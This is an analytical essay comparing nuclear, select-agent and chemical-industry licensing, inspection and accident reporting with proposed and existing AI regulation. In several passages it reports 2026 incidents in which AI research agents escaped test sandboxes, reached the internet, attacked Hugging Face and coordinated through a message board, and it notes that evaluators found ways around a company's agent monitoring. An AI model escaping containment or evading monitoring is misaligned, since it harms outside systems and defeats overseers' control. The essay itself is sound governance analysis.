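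If the ONR refuses a licence, the applicant has no statutory right of appeal but can ask a court to review how the ONR reached its decision. In 2022 the ONR held back the licence for Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, because the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land were unresolved. It granted the licence in 2024, once the company had settled both. These issues concerned the company's control of its own project rather than the reactor.

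### Laboratories with and without licences

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American white supremacist, obtained plague bacteria by mail. Hadshar gives this as one reason Congress passed the first select agent provisions the next year. Congress strengthened them after the anthrax letters of 2001. The government must now register the laboratory and approve everyone who has access to the agents, after an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars some people outright, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A few experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate permission.

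The scheme requires permission only for work with agents on the select agent list. This is its main weakness, because a new pathogen is not covered until somebody adds it. An expert told Hadshar that lists suit biology particularly badly now that scientists can make new biological structures, and that the problem will grow as AI helps them do so. Some scientists also complain that listing an agent makes it harder to develop protection against it.

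Under the NIH Guidelines, a researcher who wants to engineer a dangerous pathogen generally needs the biosafety committee's approval before starting. A few experiments need NIH's own approval. For many less risky experiments, the researcher only has to tell the committee when the work begins. These rules don't bind an institution that takes no NIH money.

Canada closed this gap with its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, whose licensing rules took full effect in December 2015. With few exceptions, anyone who works with a human pathogen above the lowest risk group needs a federal licence, regardless of who funds the work. People who handle the agents most useful for weapons also need a security clearance. One of Hadshar's experts considered Canada's system among the best in the world.

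Hadshar's example of a rich American who could lawfully build a pathogenic flu in a basement needs qualification. H5N1 bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 virus are select agents, so the basement's owner would have to register. Ordinary seasonal flu is not a select agent, and the select agent rules would not stop someone from using private money to make it more dangerous.

US policy on gain-of-function research also works mainly through funding. President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern. It paused such work in the United States and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. The office missed the deadline, and the government did not announce a general end to federal support for the work until July 2026. An institution that violates the order can lose federal research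 money for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy to address research done without federal funding, including new legislation if existing powers proved too weak.

This funding restriction is stricter than a licence for scientists who depend on federal money, because no extra precaution will get them permission, but it is much weaker for a wealthy private laboratory that does not seek federal funding.

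### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, a subject few AI laws mention. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but nobody in the state government can refuse a training run or a launch in advance.

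New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Even the original version did not require a licence, because the developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable and the state would have had to challenge that decision in court.

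The EU AI Act gives regulators more power, but it doesn't require a company to get approval before training or selling a model. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations or the company learns that it will. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the company must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

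The Commission may soon use these powers in response to the agent attacks of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. In October the Commission had asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies.

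It is unclear whether the law covers the attacks, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that it meant to test its agents in closed sandboxes, and the Commission could reply that the agents ended up in the real world. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

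If the companies are right about the exemption, the law does not cover the stage at which their agents did the damage. Nuclear licensing has no such exemption. In Britain, even a research reactor that will never sell electricity needs a site licence. Serious accidents can happen during tests, as the explosion of Chernobyl's Unit 4 did.

### Proposals for an AI licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and have the power to revoke licences. He cited the IAEA as a precedent, as Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. That July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They discussed requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to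 develop one, to enforce safety standards. They also worried that licensing could slow innovation and protect the largest companies from competition.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how licensing could develop from weaker requirements. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each run, and eventually wait for approval. Auditors would look for secret runs in large data centres, and a regulator would decide on each release after independent tests. A government could deny advanced chips to any company that refused to take part. This is plausible because few companies make the chips. Belfield counted one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear exporters control.

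US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under their bill, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models, and a developer that released one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This comes close to a licence, but a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model even if it did badly in the tests. Judge and his co-authors, also in 2025, called for an agency with real licensing powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants every country to have a regulator that licenses frontier developers, supervises them before, during and after development, and prohibits certain AI abilities, such as unauthorised replication.

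Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of critical systems, thought the companies' positions on regulation were inconsistent. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, pointed out that Altman had asked for nuclear-style licences for powerful future models while complaining that the EU's draft AI Act would over-regulate existing ones. He had said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply.

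She argued from engineering that small failures combine into large ones, which is why nuclear regulators control every component of a plant, down to the concrete. A company that cannot prevent the harms its current models do, such as discrimination or cheaper cyberattacks, is therefore poorly prepared for anything worse. She wanted regulators to apply existing nuclear methods to high-risk uses of AI rather than require a general licence for AI. Because AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software, she expected a general licence to restrict far too much and to reserve basic tools for a privileged few.

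Altman's later statements support the charge. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The charge fits the rest of the industry less well. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although that bill gave nobody the power to refuse approval.

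It is also consistent to believe that future models need a licence and present ones do not. Khlaaf's point about small failures is a good reply, and the attack on Hugging Face supports it, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through an ordinary service for installing software. Her description of the larger dangers as speculative, written nearly three years before the attack, has held up less well.

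Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of comparing their technology to nuclear power while using a supposed arms race with China to discard the risk limits developed in the nuclear age. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. A licence puts that division into practice, since the developer supplies the evidence and someone else makes the decision. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, add that governments are now weakening nuclear regulation itself to serve AI.

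### What the licence would cover

A reactor licence covers a company, a site and a machine that stay together for decades. In AI, these are often separate. A developer may train a model in one company's data centre, run it in another's and hire a third company to build the test environments. A legislature therefore has to choose what to license. Two awkward cases help to compare the options: a dangerous model trained with less computing than the legal threshold, and a model that a company uses internally before releasing it, or never releases.

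Lawmakers set thresholds in computing operations because a company can calculate these before it trains a model, whereas it learns what the model can do only afterwards. For most language models, a rough formula is enough:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and uses 37 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights) per token. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, six times as many, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests.

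Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so it still covers only the few largest models. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the abilities of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 10²⁵ operations. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering the same hazard. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly.

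| Licence for | Dangerous model below the threshold | Internal use before release |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Covered if the company already needs a licence for other models | Covered |
| The computing site | Covered if the work happens at a licensed site | Covered at licensed sites |
| The training run | Missed | Covered only by conditions set in advance |
| The model | Covered only if abilities, not computing, trigger the licence | Covered after testing |
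| The release | Covered only if abilities trigger the licence | Missed |
| The person | Covered if the job triggers the licence | Covered |

A licence for each release is the easiest kind to imagine, because regulators already approve medicines this way. It matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them. But it would not have covered the incidents of 2026, in which the agents did their damage during training and testing. It also would not cover the internal model described in Anthropic's August risk report, because the company never intended to release that model.

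Licensing the training run moves the decision earlier, and it would at least have applied to OpenAI in May, when the company was training the research models that got out. But the regulator would be judging a model that did not yet exist, much as a biosafety committee judges an experiment from a written plan. Belfield thought the burden would be light because a company trained a frontier model only once or twice a year. Leading companies now release new models every few months and keep training them after the main run, so regulators would face frequent applications and disputes over which changes counted as new runs.

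A licence for the model itself could depend on what the model can do, which is closer to the actual hazard. But finding that out requires testing the model, which is dangerous if the sandbox fails to contain it. The regulator would therefore need to approve the test environment before it could assess the model.

Data centres are large and hard to hide, so a site licence would be relatively easy to enforce. It would also cover internal use. But a data centre's owner may know little about what its customers run there. Under one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor could tell whether a chip was busy but not what it was computing. A small, efficient model also might not need a large site.

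Individual licences would suit a few jobs at AI companies. In a reactor's control room, a handful of people can do most of the harm or prevent it. Their nearest equivalent at an AI company may be whoever confirms that a test environment is closed. A named person whose licence depended on checking the internet connection might have caught the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Background checks like those for people who handle select agents could also cover staff who can copy a model's weights. But neither measure would control an agent that acts unsupervised for hours.

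A licence for the company has the broadest scope, and it would let a regulator ask about competence and ownership, as the ONR did at Sizewell C. But withdrawing it is too drastic for most faults, especially once hospitals and banks depend on the company's models. Hold points, which Britain uses, let the regulator refuse one step without closing the company. A frontier developer might have hold points before a large training run, before agents get tools that could reach the internet, before staff use a new model widely and before release.

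OpenAI's restart of its tests on 8 July 2026 would have been a natural hold point, where the company would have had to convince an outsider that the agents could no longer get out. A regulator might also have missed the remaining flaws, but its questions about earlier escapes might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board.

Hold points would not apply to a new company that trained a dangerous model cheaply and had never needed a licence. To cover such a company, the law would have to require any developer to apply for a licence as soon as its model showed certain abilities, but a small developer might never test for them.

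## Inspection by governments and by rival companies

Southern California Edison decided on its own that its new steam generators needed no licence amendment. A regulator can find out whether such decisions are sound only by sending someone to check. In an inspection, the regulator chooses the inspector, who can enter without the company's agreement and whose findings may lead to an order or a fine. Audits, evaluations and peer reviews can look similar to an outsider, but the company usually has more control over them.

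| | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The authority | Whatever the law allows, often without notice | Orders, fines, loss of the licence |
| Audit | Usually the company, which also pays | Records and controls within an agreed scope | A critical report to the company or its board |
| Evaluation of an AI model | Usually the developer, by invitation | The model, and whatever else the developer shares | Usually whatever the developer decides |
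| Peer review | An industry body | Daily work, as seen by people who do the same job elsewhere | Pressure from other companies |

How inspectors are chosen and paid can greatly affect what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but 59 per cent did. Under the new one, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the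 limit, and the factories polluted less.

### Inspectors at reactors and laboratories

The NRC posts resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two to a site. They have offices there, and NRC rules give them the same immediate access as a regular employee. The rules also forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors can therefore observe the control room or a repair at any hour without notice. Plant owners pay for the inspections through fees but have no say in who the inspectors are. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant so that inspectors do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

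Two resident inspectors can see only a sample of the work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns much of the rest from the company. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a 1999 complaint by the American watchdog group POGO, listed 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified. Resident inspectors were at Davis-Besse while acid ate through the reactor lid. The NRC's own review found that its staff had known of some symptoms and not followed them up.

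In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which concentrates inspection on the plants with the worst records. The NRC gives each fault a colour based on how much the fault raised the plant's core damage frequency. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million per year, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher.

Take the simplified plant from the earlier example, which loses outside power once in 20 years and whose generators then fail one time in 100. With a working steam-driven pump, this sequence damages the core 0.00001 times a year. With a broken pump the figure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, an increase of 0.00049. The colour then depends on how long the pump stayed broken:

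- One week: 0.00049 × 1/52 ≈ 0.000009, which is white.
- One month: 0.00049 × 1/12 ≈ 0.00004, which is yellow.
- One year: 0.00049, which is red.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives each inspection finding a colour, from green for the least serious to red for the most serious, and publishes the colours. A company that finds its own faults quickly gets a milder colour. A plant with nothing worse than green gets only the routine inspections. A single red finding moves a plant to the fourth of five levels of oversight, where a large team examines the whole plant. A plant at the fifth level is not allowed to operate.

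Laboratories that hold select agents have no resident inspectors. Federal teams inspect a laboratory before first registering it and before each renewal, which is due at least every three years. They can also arrive unannounced in between. They compare freezer contents with the inventory and check locks, airflow, training records and emergency plans. The two agencies that run the scheme also own some of the laboratories, so each inspects the other's. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office found that this did not make the scheme independent. It also reported doubts about whether the inspections concentrated on the riskiest work. For instance, inspectors cannot tell by counting vials whether somebody took a drop from one and grew more.

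In 2015, a private company in Maryland discovered the worst problem that the scheme's inspectors are known to have missed. It tested a sample from an Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, and anthrax bacteria grew. The laboratory was on the federal register and had been shipping live anthrax for about a decade, while its staff believed they had killed the bacteria.

### Three Mile Island and the operators' institute

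The accident at Three Mile Island began early on 28 March 1979, and a stuck valve leaked for more than two hours before anyone blocked it. Two days later, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of 12 under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's report, published in October, criticised the operators' training and the confusing control room. It also blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which it thought was so occupied with licensing new plants that it neglected existing ones. The report recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter strengthened the chairman's powers instead.

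The commission also told the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. Executives had begun planning a body to do this within months of the accident, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta that December. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he recruited many people from Rickover's navy.

The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate. Another meltdown at the country's worst-run plant might have turned the public and Congress against all the others, however well run. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, takes its title from this predicament and describes the resulting self-regulation as a surprising success.

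About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who know from their own jobs what a badly planned repair looks like. They mostly watch people work rather than read procedures. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings are confidential, but once a year INPO's president shows them to the chief executives of all the companies in a closed meeting. An executive whose plant has a 4 must therefore face people he knows, each of whom has a financial interest in his doing better. The industry's mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

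Embarrassment was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. After the shutdown order, INPO's president told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, which helped to remove the company's two top executives. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

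Confidentiality makes this frankness possible, since managers will show a visiting engineer problems that they would hide from a journalist. But people who live near a plant rated 4 cannot find out its rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The public has to rely on the NRC's colour-coded ratings, which showed no sign of trouble at Davis-Besse before 2002.

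### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation without a body like the NRC to back it up. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans' already poor opinion of the chemical industry got worse. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 practices between them. But each company set its own targets, judged its own progress and sent in the result with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

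*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The study used the reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme at the start and 160 at the end. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

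The firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms that did not, and after joining they improved no faster. In some of the models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress that the programme had not caused.

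Emissions are a poor proxy for severe accidents, and the evidence on accidents is more favourable to the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Firms that join may differ from those that don't, so they isolated the programme's effect by using regulators' pressure on firms over pollution, which affects whether a firm joins but should not affect its accidents. They estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. In a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. A likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of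 the pollution leaves the site.

The association later replaced its codes and, from 2005, required an independent certifier to approve each member. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents.

This is less surprising if a certifier can report a failing but nobody punishes it. A company that considers only money will skip a precaution when the saving is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the precaution costs $10 million and an examiner would notice its absence half the time, the penalty has to exceed $20 million (10 ÷ 0.5). If the examiner would always notice, a penalty above $10 million would be enough, but with no penalty the company would still skip the precaution.

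The programme may also have helped the industry by protecting its reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others once the industry had a self-regulatory body. Such a programme can protect reputations even if it does nothing about its members' emissions, so legislators may relax their scrutiny without good reason.

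King and Lenox drew on Rees's work to explain why INPO did better. It had fewer members, and government regulation left them little reason to compete, since a utility usually had its region to itself. It also had behind it the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". One can add that a meltdown ruins the reactor's owner, as an explosion ruins a chemical plant. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Outsiders have to impose them partly because competition law restricts how far a trade association can punish its own members, and they have to be informed because otherwise they couldn't tell a bad company from a good one.

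### Who gets to look inside an AI company

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, is the closest thing AI developers have to a trade body for safety. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes guidance on good practice, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not rate its members or send teams into their offices.

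In the summer of 2025, two of the members, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran safety tests on the other's models, with some of the safeguards switched off, and published the results. This peer review covered products already on sale, whereas an INPO team would have looked at how the companies worked, including who was responsible for closing the sandbox.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more. METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. It also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and reported several ways around it. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework that the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. The framework lets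 a company submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before public release. Testing in that period would have missed the escapes of 2026, as would licensing each release.

In September 2026 Anthropic offered outside evaluators permanent access. This is closer to a resident inspector's access than separate invitations for each new model would be, and it lets evaluators learn what normal work looks like and notice when it changes. But a resident inspector does not need the owner's continuing goodwill, and an evaluator who does may hesitate to report a harsh finding. Readers cannot tell whether that has happened. Only the European Commission has a legal right to examine a frontier model against its developer's wishes.

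### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks for four layers of control:

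1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in use, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

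The layers are sensible, and the first covers the stage at which the agents escaped. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies have now agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract.

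A company could also choose a lenient auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might examine controls it had helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Gujarat experiment supports the worry about auditors whom the audited company picks and pays. Financial auditing had the same problem. After Enron collapsed, its auditor having approved its accounts, Congress in 2002 set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but AI auditing has no equivalent.

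Even an excellent auditor could not order a company to do anything. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who could make a company stop deploying a model that an auditor had found dangerous. Under the accord, the company's own directors hold that power.

### An INPO for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, were more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argued that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum can reduce risk by using the companies' own expertise, without burdening them too much. That expertise matters because few people outside the companies know how a large training run works. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so they were not proposing that industry bodies replace government.

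In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applied Rees's idea to the largest AI companies. He wrote that they increasingly understand they are hostages of one another, and that the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint for acting before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences. He also thought that government regulation "remains essential".

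The oil industry has tried to copy INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission proposed a self-policing body on INPO's model. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary of the commission's report for British railways, stresses that the commission meant this body to supplement government regulation. The commission also wanted it kept apart from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's chief lobby group, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute in 2011.

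The table compares INPO and Responsible Care with what the six companies have agreed to.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every company that runs a US nuclear plant | A tenth of chemical firms, mostly large | Six companies |
| Competition between them | Little | Strong | Very strong |
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | The company itself | An auditor whom the company hires |
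| Who sees the result | The other chief executives, the insurer, sometimes the NRC | The trade association | The company's board |
| Penalty | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | None in practice | None |

AI companies meet the condition about numbers fairly well, since a few firms build most of the strongest models. But an AI developer in China, or a new one in California, can ignore the accord, whereas a nuclear operator could not easily stay out of INPO.

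It is less clear whether AI companies are hostages of one another. One firm's accident has consequences for the rest: the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, and the European Commission has questioned both companies. But no government has yet stopped one AI company from working because of another's mistake, which is what nuclear executives feared after 1979. Rivalry also discourages AI companies from pausing, because one that pauses may lose its customers within weeks, whereas a utility whose reactor shut down did not lose its customers to the utility in the next state. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its promise to meet its full safety recommendations whatever its competitors did.

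Rivalry would make peer visits awkward too, because training methods are among the companies' most valuable secrets, but the visits need not cover them. Containment engineers from Google could spend two weeks at OpenAI examining sandboxes, network connections and alarms without learning how OpenAI trains its models. Such a team might well have asked in May 2026 why the service that installed software had its own route to the internet.

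An AI company also suffers less from its own accidents than a utility does. The escaped agents did most of their damage on other people's computers. That damage is more like chemical pollution, which Responsible Care failed to reduce, than like an explosion, which it may have succeeded in preventing. The search of its records was expensive for OpenAI, but the company kept its models and its customers. The owner of Three Mile Island lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months.

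The widest gap is the missing regulator. The largest penalty California can seek for a violation of its AI law is about what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its records. The European Commission can impose fines and withdraw a model from the market, which is much closer to what the NRC could do, but it has not yet used these powers against a frontier developer. Large customers or insurers could apply some of the pressure by refusing to deal with poorly rated companies. But somebody would first have to produce ratings that outsiders trusted, and the accord requires companies to show their audits only to their own boards.

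## Reporting accidents and near misses

Inspectors see only a sample of a company's work, so lawmakers have to decide which faults the company must report, to whom and how fast. A reportable incident is an event that a rule requires someone to report to an authority. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Nuclear operators must report many near misses, whereas the new AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm.

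### Learning without disasters

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer and cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. But the Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and after about 20 minutes the operators noticed the open valve and closed off the line. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake and proposed clearer instructions. The company had not sent the new instructions to its customers when the core at Three Mile Island melted.

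Disasters are too rare for regulators to learn much from them alone. If each of the roughly 94 American power reactors just met the benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the country would expect one such accident in about 106 years. If the risk then doubled, a regulator who counted only these accidents might not notice for decades. If the same reactors had ten serious near misses a year, a rise to 20 would be obvious almost at once.

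Near misses are informative only if they have the same causes as disasters. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken comfort from a low rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts. That rate was a poor guide to the risk that a tower full of fuel would overflow.

### What nuclear operators report

An American plant must telephone the NRC by a deadline that depends on the event:

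- One hour after declaring an emergency.
- Four hours after, for example, an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor.
- Eight hours after finding, for example, serious damage to a barrier around the fuel, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working.

For most such events, the owner must also send a written report on the causes, possible consequences and repairs within 60 days. The NRC publishes both kinds of report and posts the telephone notices in an online log, usually within days.

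An automatic shutdown normally means that a safety system worked. The plant must still report it, because something made the shutdown necessary and other plants may have the same fault.

The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 to tell the public how severe an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Tokaimura was rated 4, Three Mile Island 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi 7. Each country rates its own events, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan's regulator first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7 after a month.

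For learning, the NRC's accident precursor programme is more useful. The agency began it in 1979 on the advice of the panel that had criticised the Reactor Safety Study. Analysts take an event that really happened and calculate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. Suppose that a storm cuts off the simplified plant described earlier, whose generators fail one time in 100 and whose steam-driven pump fails one time in 50:

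1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

The NRC calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The storm would count as an ordinary precursor even if the generators started perfectly. If the pump had been out for repair that day, the chance would have been 1 in 100, making the storm a significant precursor.

The corroded lid at Davis-Besse scored about 6 in 1,000. The analysts also counted two other faults, which could have let debris block the supply of recirculated cooling water and damage the emergency pumps. No event in the next two decades reached 1 in 1,000. The scores depend on the quality of the risk models, but they rank events by how little protection was left. They therefore capture events like the one at Davis-Besse, which a list of that year's injuries would have missed.

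### Laboratories

A laboratory that discovers the theft, loss or release of a select agent must notify the federal programme immediately and send a form within seven days. "Release" includes a spill outside a safety cabinet or the exposure of a worker, so most releases never leave the building. The programme's annual reports have typically listed between 150 and 250 releases, around ten losses and no thefts. CDC scientists who reviewed 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 found 11 infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else.

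These numbers cover only select agents. Institutions under the NIH Guidelines must also report accidents with engineered material, some immediately and others within 30 days. But tuberculosis bacteria are not a select agent, although they require BSL-3 precautions. If a worker at a company with no NIH funding caught a non-engineered strain from a culture, a doctor would report the tuberculosis case to the health department, but the company would not have to report the accident to any federal biosafety office.

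Since December 2015, Canada has required almost every laboratory that needs a pathogen licence to report exposures, regardless of who funds the work. The Public Health Agency publishes an analysis each year. In 2019 it counted 60 exposure incidents affecting 86 people. With about 1,000 licences in force, this is roughly six incidents per 100 licences, the kind of basic rate that Hadshar's expert said the field lacked. Some of the variation from year to year will reflect how honestly laboratories report accidents rather than how many they have.

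### What the AI laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
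| Most urgent cases | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, on the same condition | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
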